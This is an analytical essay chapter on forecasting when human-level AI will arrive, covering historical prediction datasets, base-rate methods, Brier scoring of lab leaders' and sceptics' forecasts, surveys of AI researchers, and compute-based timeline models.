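### Differences between groups

For AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, researchers removed duplicates, survey results and predictions that weren't really about general AI, and added some that were missing. This left 65 of them. The researchers then sorted the forecasters by field. Armstrong recounted his own result using the same four groups, and Grace published his figures:

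| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though two of the medians are based on only six predictions each. Armstrong's recount still shows the preference for dates 10 to 25 years away, except among the "others".

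The 18-year gap between the predictions of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers is hard to interpret. AGI researchers have thought more about the question, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose the field. AI Impacts (2015) estimated that such selection biases likely amount to decades. A lab leader's timeline has the same problem, since few people would run an AGI company if they expected AGI in 2100.

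People who volunteer predictions also tend to give earlier dates than people who answer surveys. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest roughly matched them. The typical difference was around a decade. People with startling forecasts have more reason to publish them, so the predictions that reach the news probably skew early.

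The dataset is also less varied than its size suggests. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Many of these people had read and argued with one another, so their agreement on a date isn't independent confirmation.

### Do people predict AGI just in time for themselves?

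Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed the "Maes-Garreau law" in *The Maes-Garreau Point* in 2007. According to the law, people predict that technologies they hope for will arrive within their own lifetimes or, in its stronger form, just before they die. Pattie Maes of MIT had noticed this pattern in predictions that people would copy their minds into computers, and the journalist Joel Garreau had noticed something similar in predictions about other technologies. If the law held for AGI, forecasts would reflect the forecasters' fear of death more than the facts about AI.

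The data count against the strong form. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the life expectancy of the people who made 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predictions (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years until AI. If the strong form were true, a 30-year-old would predict AI in about 50 years and a 70-year-old in about ten, and the correlation would be close to −1.

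AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law may still fit predictions about mind copying, which could save the forecaster's life, though Maes did not keep her data. The weaker form of the law, that many people expect AGI at some point before they die, is probably true. But they would also expect this if they had good reasons to think AGI will arrive within a few decades.

### A base rate from 70 years of failure

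The simplest way to turn the record into a number is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events whose chances are unknown. If something has failed to happen in n trials, the rule gives:

chance at the next trial = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

chance within the next k trials = k ÷ (n + 1 + k)

AI became a field of research at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then counts as one trial, and Brockman and Huang are wrong that AGI has already arrived, then n is 70. The chance of AGI arriving in the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%, and the chance for the next five years is 5/76, or about 6.6%. The cumulative chance reaches 50% only after another 71 years.

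The rule assumes that every year is alike and that we know nothing except the count of failures. Both assumptions are badly wrong for AI. A year of work in 1960, by a few dozen people with an IBM 704, was not the same kind of attempt as a year in which companies commit hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres. One could count units of effort instead of years. If total effort to date doubles every T years, Laplace's rule with very small units becomes:

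chance within five years = 1 − 2^(−5/T)

The choice of trial then changes the result enormously:

| What counts as a trial | Chance within five years |
|---|---|
| Each year since Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence | 6.1% |
| Each year since 1956 | 6.6% |
| Each year since 2012, when deep neural networks took off | 25% |
| Each unit of effort, if the total doubles every ten years | 29% |
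| Each unit of effort, if the total doubles every five years | 50% |

None of these rows is the right one. The method gives anything from 6% to 50% depending on a choice nobody can settle, so it is a weak guide.

The rule also leaves out what we know about AI's abilities, so it would give the same 6.6% if the best system in the world could still only tell squares from circles. Sarma and colleagues argue that trends in compute carry information about the future because they follow from the economics of hardware. They also point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against, so nobody knows how much better the direct evidence is than the base rate. The 6.6% is still a useful starting point, and anyone who puts the chance at 90% should be able to say what evidence moved them so far from it.

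### "They have always said this"

Past claims that human-level AI was close were somewhat less common than sceptics suggest when they cite them against new ones. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems, and researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against overselling these systems. The MIRI collection contains only three dated predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992.

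The six predictions from before 1980 were also unusually optimistic. All of them were shorter than the dataset's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time, or (1/2)⁶. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found that forecasts from before and after 2000 looked ahead by very similar amounts, so the predicted date for AGI has tended to move later as time passes.

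Even so, the argument proves little about the present. Failed predictions from the 1960s barely help to choose between AGI arriving in 2030 and in 2130, because they would have failed in either case. In 1996, someone could have dismissed the prospect of a computer chess champion by pointing to 39 years of failed promises, but a computer beat the world champion the next year.

Armstrong and Sotala unintentionally gave another example. They distinguished progress through hard work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, and they took its age as a hint that a proof wasn't close. Laplace's rule, applied in 2012 to 153 years of failure, would have given about an 8% chance of a proof by 2026. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a proof in Lean that he had made with Claude, as Linford reported. Events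 with an 8% chance do happen, but the rule didn't account for computers getting better at mathematics.

The old failures are more useful as warnings about particular arguments. Early researchers took success at chess as a sign that the rest of intelligence would follow, and anyone who treats mathematical proofs alone as a sign of AGI is reasoning the same way. Armstrong and Sotala also objected to predicting AI's arrival from growing computer power without showing that AI needs no new insight. That objection applies to de Freitas's 2022 thread.

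### Old forecasts that have lasted

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, predicted much better than Simon or Minsky. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which it would be hard to describe the job of any single part because a "group of components together performs such and such function". This is a fair description of a modern neural network. Two years later he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He gave no date for human-level AI, which made it easier to be right. He also warned that forecasters tend to be too conservative, because they assume straight-line progress while technology grows exponentially.

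Armstrong and Sotala quote Kurzweil's forecast that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" as a prediction that can be checked without rewording. That is a little generous, since the result depends on how long the conversation lasts and who the judges are. They summarise Turing's own forecast as a 30% pass rate by 2000, which no machine achieved in time. AGI Society cites results from earlier GPT models as evidence on the test, so Kurzweil may already be right under lenient rules. Under strict rules, with expert judges and hours of questions, his forecast has about three years left to come true.

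## Score recent predictions by lab leaders and by sceptics

Recent predictions are easier to grade than Simon's or Minsky's, because many had deadlines of only a year or two and the evidence is better. They are also easy to grade unfairly. If someone makes 20 predictions and gets half right, a critic can accurately list ten failures and an admirer ten successes.

A fair scorer works in this order:

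1. Choose the speakers and the period before looking at any results.
2. Collect all their dated predictions, including the dull ones.
3. Fix the wording, and write down what would count as success, before checking what happened.
4. Mark each prediction right, wrong, partly right, not yet due or untestable.
5. Note how far off the wrong ones were. A prediction that comes true eight months late is a smaller error than one that never comes true.

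The third step eliminates a surprising number of predictions. LabDerIA, a laboratory at Mexico's Universidad Panamericana, took 65 expert predictions about AI and law in 2025, split them into 141 claims and checked each by hand. Its *Predictions Ranking Methodology* reports that the claims came with no probabilities, firm deadlines or criteria for judging them, and that many were so vague they could hardly turn out wrong.

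### The Brier score

When a forecaster does give a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Each prediction scores (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event fails to happen, someone who gave it 90% scores 0.81, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.09. A forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have done better to say 50% every time, since that always scores 0.25.

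If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who says p can expect to score:

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is luck, which no forecaster can avoid. The second part is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. For an event with a true chance of 30%, a forecast of 30% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 90% scores 0.57. A single result can still favour the worse forecaster, so a record needs many predictions, which should also be of a similar kind. Calibration Ledger, a project for scoring forecasts, does not rank people across subjects, because a weather forecast for tomorrow is not comparable to a political forecast for ten years ahead.

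Few public statements about AI include the probability needed to score them. In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". His penalty is 0.30 if "probably" meant 55% and 0.81 if it meant 90%, so the score depends mostly on how the scorer interprets that word. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review by jessicata on the forum LessWrong, includes one exception. The developer Aidan McLau gave a probability of 0.6 that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his penalty is 0.36.

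### Amodei and 90 percent of the code

The score for Dario Amodei's best-known prediction depends heavily on its exact wording. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that within a year AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code", though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. People often leave out the "may" when they quote the second statement, although that word makes it almost impossible for the statement to be wrong.

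The first statement has a clear deadline, September 2025, but Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt took the prediction to mean code at Amodei's own company, which he considered the charitable reading, and counted lines that employees merged into shared software. He estimated that AI was writing about 50% of those lines seven months after the prediction. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% if one also counted useful scripts that people ran once and threw away.

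A commenter on jessicata's review doubted that this reading was charitable, since AI might write a larger share of the code at companies doing routine work. Later figures support Greenblatt. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the company's own figure for the share of its code written by AI in May 2026, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives Google's for April. Both are well above what ordinary programmers report in DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), which covers more than 400 companies, and in JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which surveyed over 15,000 developers.

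| Whose code | When | Share written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged lines | October 2025 | About 50% (estimate) | Redwood Research |
| 400+ companies | January to March 2026 | 27.4% | DX |
| Google, new code | April 2026 | 75% | EconoTimes |
| 400+ companies | April to June 2026 | 51.9% | DX |
| Anthropic, merged lines | May 2026 | More than 80% | Anthropic |
| Developers worldwide | May to July 2026 | About 47% | JetBrains |

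These measures differ, and the two surveys rely on people's memories and guesses. But none reaches 90%, even many months after the deadline, so the prediction was wrong on any ordinary reading. It came much closer at Anthropic than elsewhere. AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's code before February 2025 and over 80% fifteen months later, so anyone who dismissed the prediction as absurd missed a very large change.

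Amodei handled the missed prediction badly. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When pressed, he said this applied to many teams, but "not uniformly". Reporters repeated the first version. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, put the share of the company's code written by AI at "pretty much 100%". Four months later the official figure was "more than 80%". Anthropic says its leaders' higher estimates include scripts and experimental code, and that the official count misses some AI-written lines.

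Because Amodei had named a range of three to six months, Greenblatt took him to mean about a 65% chance within six months, which would give a Brier score of 0.42, a bad miss but not a disgraceful one. Greenblatt was more worried that Amodei hadn't admitted the error. He also worried that criticism like his own would teach executives to stop making checkable predictions, and suggested praising those who make them.

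Amodei made another prediction at Davos in January 2026, when he said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of what software engineers do. That range ends in January 2027.

### Agents, radiologists and discoveries

Sam Altman predicted that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they would "materially change the output of companies". The first part came true for programmers, who began giving whole tasks to coding agents that year. The second part is doubtful. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents made programmers more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output or to employment, because colleagues had to review the extra code. Reviews took longer, and more changes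 needed revision. "Partly right" seems a fair score, though the word "may" makes Altman's prediction hard to prove wrong, as it did Amodei's.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the most quoted failed prediction. He said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. In the recording he adds that it might take ten, which most retellings leave out. The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, to 36,024, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). That rise shows that his advice was bad, but it doesn't show that his prediction about ability was false, since hospitals might keep radiologists for other reasons. But the prediction also failed, because by 2021 AI had matched specialists only at certain narrow image-reading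 tasks. The ten years have now passed too, and hospitals still employ radiologists.

In 2025 Musk repeated his mistake with more confidence, saying that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year, and "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure". The end of 2026 is now less than four weeks away. Epoch found that no recent model met its staff standard on any task, which makes a miss almost certain. Because "for sure" implies a probability near 100%, a miss would give him a Brier score close to 1.

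Other predictions from inside the labs did well. Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, predicted in 2025 that models would "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours) by mid-2026". If this is read as a time horizon, which requires success only half the time, it was right by a wide margin. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and later at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

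OpenAI was too cautious about its own work. In late 2025 it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In September 2026 it announced its Navier–Stokes solution, a larger discovery than it had forecast for that year. *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) covers the announcement and the dispute over credit. McLau's prediction was about eight months too early, and the model was not from the series he had named.

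OpenAI's plan to build an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 is harder to grade. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026) describes this as an internal milestone, to be followed by a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028. A company may sensibly set a goal that it has only a 40% chance of reaching, so missing one doesn't mean it made a bad forecast. OpenAI says it met this goal, but nobody else has judged the result, so the outcome remains unsettled.

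### Predictions that were too cautious

The best-measured errors in the other direction come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. The institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, about events that have since happened. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold.

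Two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, had publicly disagreed about nearly the same question, so there are four forecasts to compare:

| Forecaster | Chance given to gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | More than 16% | Below 0.71 |
| AI experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | Less than 8% | Above 0.85 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |

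All four scored much worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50%. The tournament's participants also underestimated progress on standard benchmarks. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the level that models reached on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the experts had given it 21.4%. They made similar errors on two tests of knowledge and reading. One wave of progress settled all these questions, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Still, superforecasters had earned their reputation on other subjects, and on AI they did worse than the specialists whose enthusiasm they might have been expected to correct.

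Jessica Taylor, who writes as jessicata, judged that one of her own predictions had underestimated AI models. In 2023 she chose a small puzzle that involved writing 20 words with certain words repeated in a row. She guessed that even if models solved it by 2025, they would fail at something similar that people find easy. She attributed her error mainly to reasoning models.

ARC Prize expected people to stay more efficient than AI at unfamiliar games, but corrected this after about six months. It published the original hypothesis and the correction together in its post on Astra's results, and Amodei could have done the same. It added that people are still more efficient than brute-force methods, which try large numbers of moves.

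François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, reviewed that post before it appeared. He had long been a respected critic of scaling, but in August 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel he had cut his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five because models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar problems. He remained doubtful about AI as a business. Asked in 2025 when the AI bubble would burst, he suggested 2026 and said, "What cannot go on forever eventually stops." Anthropic completed its record share sale in November. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the shares soon fell below their initial price, but the fall was far too small to count as a crash.

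In May 2022, Tristan Greene feared that AGI was decades or even centuries away. If "decades" means at least two, this forecast can't be confirmed before 2042, but it would be proved wrong if AGI arrived sooner. His supporting claim that AI systems of the time were no more intelligent than a toaster has held up less well than the forecast.

People who are not sceptics also make cautious forecasts. Greenblatt, who considers an AI takeover quite possible, expected in 2025 that time horizons would double about every 170 days and reach two working weeks (80 hours) around the start of 2028. At METR's latest rate, a time horizon of 27 hours would reach 80 hours in under six months, by about May 2027.

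### The Marcus and Brundage bet

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage turned their ten tasks into a bet that runs until the end of 2027. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight of them, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. On money alone, Brundage should have accepted only if he put his chance of winning above 10/11, or about 91%. He may have accepted with less confidence than that, since the money goes to charity and a public test has value of its own.

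Three of the ten tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel, all with little or no human help. Because the threshold is eight, Marcus wins if AI fails at these three, even if it succeeds at the other seven.

Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 "No single system will solve more than 4" of the tasks, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. jessicata marked him correct, judging that AI could perhaps understand a new novel, which was one of the tasks, but couldn't do four of them. One of her readers thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably also pass the programming task, which requires 10,000 lines of bug-free code.

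Models have improved considerably since then. AGI Society describes how Astra helped formalise the Navier–Stokes proof, which comes close to another of the tasks, although the bet requires AI to do this for arbitrary proofs. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the task of mastering a new video game within hours, although commercial games are much richer. The Navier–Stokes result is the best candidate for a Nobel-level discovery, and a judge could reasonably accept or reject it. Marcus cited the ten tasks to dispute Jensen Huang's claim in September that AGI had arrived. With a year to go, Marcus is probably still favoured to win the bet, because he would lose only if the judges accepted that AI had done at least one of the three prize-level tasks and all seven others.

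### Public scorekeepers

Several projects now grade AI predictions in public, but they choose and judge them differently. AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". Its statement of purpose does not name the people behind it. In early September 2026 it had 11 forecasts. Of the five that had come due, it marked one as a hit (the Olympiad gold medal) and four as misses (Hinton's, Amodei's, Altman's and Musk's first).

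For each forecast, the site gives a grading rule, dated evidence and a history of changes to the verdict. It keeps its news feed separate from the evidence used for grading. As a check, two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, grade forecasts without seeing the site's verdicts. This guards against careless grading but not against a badly chosen rule. Musk also runs the company that makes Grok, so its independence is doubtful when it grades his forecasts.

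The site's scoring rules matter as much as its verdicts. It tests Hinton's prediction by whether radiologists lost their jobs, but he had predicted that AI would outperform them. It counts Yudkowsky's prediction as a hit, although he had only said that the chance was above 16%. With only five cases, a success rate of one in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Predictions that get a lot of attention also tend to be extreme, so a list of them will probably make forecasters look worse than they are.

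The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has a longer record. Benaich's team makes about ten predictions a year and grades them a year later. Of the 69 graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. Grading their own predictions is an obvious weakness, but they publish a reason for every verdict and never edit the original wording. They found that their misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for instance, they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training one model within a year, which happened later than that. They have also been too cautious, as when they expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off.

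The choice of people varies just as much. AI Prophecy Index follows Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra, three researchers known for taking rapid progress seriously, so it cannot show whether sceptics do better. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a single essay, in which Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, forecast AGI by about 2027. It states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, a good practice that few other scorekeepers follow. The clearest miss it found was Aschenbrenner's prediction that openly available models would fade.

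### What the record supports

The table below lists the main predictions. Most of them are famous, so this is not the fair selection described at the start of the section.

| Made | Who | Prediction | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Hinton | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Wrong |
| May 2022 | Greene | AGI is "decades more away — centuries, perhaps" | 2042 or later | Not yet due |
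| 2022 | Superforecasters; AI experts | 2.3% and 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold | 2025 | Much too low |
| 2023 | Taylor | Models will fail at simple word puzzles | 2025 | Wrong, too cautious |
| March 2024 | Musk | AI "smarter than any single human" | 2025 | Wrong |
| January 2025 | Altman | Agents "join the workforce" and change companies' output | 2025 | Partly right |
| March 2025 | Amodei | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Wrong |
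| 2025 | Marcus | No system does more than four of the ten tasks | 2025 | Right |
| 2025 | Schrittwieser | Models work for "full days" | Mid-2026 | Right |
| 2025 | OpenAI | "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Right, but too cautious |
| By February 2026 | OpenAI | Intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | Unsettled; OpenAI says yes |
| By March 2026 | ARC Prize | People stay more efficient at new games | None given | Wrong, too cautious |

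Six of the predictions here by people in the industry have come due and have a verdict, too few to show whether the industry predicts technical ability better than its use in the economy. Four were about ability. Two of those were fully right, and the other two, by Hinton and Musk, were wrong. Neither of the two predictions about use was fully right. If the subject made no difference, both successes would still fall among the four predictions about ability 40% of the time. The successful predictions also looked less than a year or so ahead, which may matter more than their subject.

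Evidence from outside the table is mixed on whether use lags behind ability. The figures on code suggest it does, since the labs are far ahead of other companies that have much the same tools. Chen and Stratton's finding about code review also fits. But the State of AI Report did slightly better on products and adoption (75%, counting partial hits as half) than on research (63%). Those percentages come from only 10 and 16 predictions, so the difference could easily be chance. The report did much worse on investment and geopolitics, at 38% each.

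Sceptics most often underestimated AI on single tasks that a computer can mark, while enthusiasts most often overestimated the range of tasks it could do. All three clear underestimates concerned a particular task with a definite score or answer: Olympiad problems, word puzzles and small games. Marcus was right about a mixed set of tasks that included long, open-ended work. Musk wrongly predicted that AI would be better than everyone at everything. This pattern fits Astra's strengths and weaknesses, but it too rests on fewer than ten cases.

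Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded, eight overestimated AI, but she warns that this partly reflects who publishes predictions. People who thought in 2024 that nothing much would happen had little reason to post about it, so lists like hers seldom include predictions that underestimated AI.

The errors varied widely in size. McLau was about eight months early on a Millennium Prize problem. Hospitals still have a shortage of radiologists five years after Hinton's first deadline. Another forecaster expected a model to reach 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The best score then was 37.2%, and nine months later Astra had reached only 57.2%, even with tools.

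## Compare surveys and independent forecasts

Lab leaders mostly expect human-level AI between the end of 2026 (Altman's estimate) and 2035 (the latest date in Hassabis's range). People who don't run AI companies have given dates from 2027 to 2116. Much of that range comes from differences in what people were asked and when.

### The large survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey asked about two goals and told respondents to assume that science continues without disruption. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than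 human workers.

| Goal | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The forecast date for the first goal moved 13 years earlier, and the date for the second moved 48 years earlier, between two surveys about a year apart. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the surveys and are the most likely reason for the change, though the surveys can't show that.

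The surveyed researchers did not dismiss the labs' dates, although people often cite their 2047 estimate as the sober alternative. They gave a 10% chance to machines outperforming people at every task by 2027. Their answers are also more than three years old and predate reasoning models.

### Why two similar goals are 69 years apart

The researchers' date for machines being able to do every occupation is 69 years later than their date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. It should be no later, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation too.

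AI Impacts, which runs the survey, put the two questions to different participants, so no individual had to contradict himself. The lead-up to the questions also differed. According to Grace and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the 774 people who answered the occupations question first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

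Some respondents may also have considered how long hospitals would take to replace surgeons, even though the question told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake in their RAND review, where they describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment.

The gap also appeared in the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 352 researchers surveyed put full automation of labour 122 years away, much later than machine intelligence.

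Even for the same milestone, estimates depend on how the question is framed. A survey can ask for the year by which the chance of reaching the milestone is 50%, or for the chance of reaching it by a given year. Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers to both, but Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

The forecast also depends on how the answers are averaged. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pooled the answers to both questions and found that the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. A quarter of the experts gave 1% or less by 2048. So the survey supports both "50% by 2047" and "20% by 2048", depending on the analysis. Pooling seems fairer to me than quoting only the earlier date, since the two questions describe nearly the same achievement, but any bias from the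 lead-up to the occupations question also affects the pooled figure.

AI Impacts has since completed a newer survey round, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the result as "sooner than we thought". The survey dates from December 2024, but RAND's review still treated the 2023 round as the latest in early 2026, which suggests that such results come out slowly.

One answer from the newer round already has an outcome. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, 21 months after researchers were asked. A median of 2054 allows some chance of a much earlier date, so the solution doesn't contradict the forecast outright, but a 28-year miss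 is a bad sign for the respondents' other dates.

### Panels and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid stale answers by surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public. Many questions have short deadlines, so the institute can score the panel long before anyone can check forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

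The eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, over the previous nine months, both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. They rated impact on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a level 7 technology and the rise of humans is a 10. A forecast of impact differs from a forecast of AGI, because AI could change society as much as electricity did while still falling short of people at many tasks, or reach human level but spread slowly.

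The panel's best-known figure comes from an earlier wave, in which the average expert gave 23% to a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030. The institute first reported this as the probability of that scenario, but the question had asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and the rest a slower one, the average answer would still be 23%, even though no expert expected a majority to choose it. The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed this out (see the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*).

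Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit forecasts and receive a score once the outcome is known, has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one requires a single system to pass a Turing test, solve common-sense language puzzles, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn an old Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one requires all of the following from one system:

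- It passes a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound.
- It assembles a model car from the instructions, using a robot.
- It averages 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

These rules make it possible to settle the questions, but they don't describe most paid work. A system that could replace every accountant and lawyer would still fail the harder question's test if it had no robot arm. Passing that test also wouldn't show that a system could run a small office. Forecasters also have to allow for wars, new laws and the chance that nobody runs the car-building test.

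Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus estimates had fallen from 50 years away to five years away as of 2025, or around 2030, even for questions with robotics thresholds. Forecasters can revise their answers at any time, so anyone citing a Metaculus date should include the day they checked it.

### How a compute model produces a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, builds the best-known model of this type. Roughly, it works like this:

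1. Estimate effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better software. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the compute, effective compute has doubled.
2. Pick a milestone and estimate how much effective compute it requires. The first milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
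3. Project the growth of effective compute from chips, staff and research, and let the growth speed up as AI does more of the research.
4. Run the model many times with different inputs. The share of runs that reach the milestone by a given date is the probability.

The second step is the hardest, because nobody has seen an automated coder. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the requirement in three ways: from METR's time horizons, from AI companies' revenue, and from how much AI speeds up programmers. It trusts the last method most and gives a simple version of it. A speed-up of 1 means AI is no help, so the model tracks the amount above 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate:

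months = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up today − 1))

Kokotajlo's own estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The table starts from mid-August 2026 and changes one input at a time:

| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
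| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

Today's speed-up matters a great deal and the target hardly at all, but the evidence on the speed-up is poor. The figure of 4 is the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overstate how much the tool helps. The figure of 1.04 comes from the low end of a METR study, which METR thought was biased downward because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

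The full model is even more sensitive to one of its inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counted 33 parameters in the version that relied on time horizons. One of them sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before, and changing it alone could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has only eight parameters, which makes it easier to check, but it still depends on current trends continuing.

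### The forecast of November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast much earlier dates. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

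METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. From METR's central estimate, the forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would have had otherwise. Less than three months earlier, they had given this less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive forecast. They then kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, and in half of those the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

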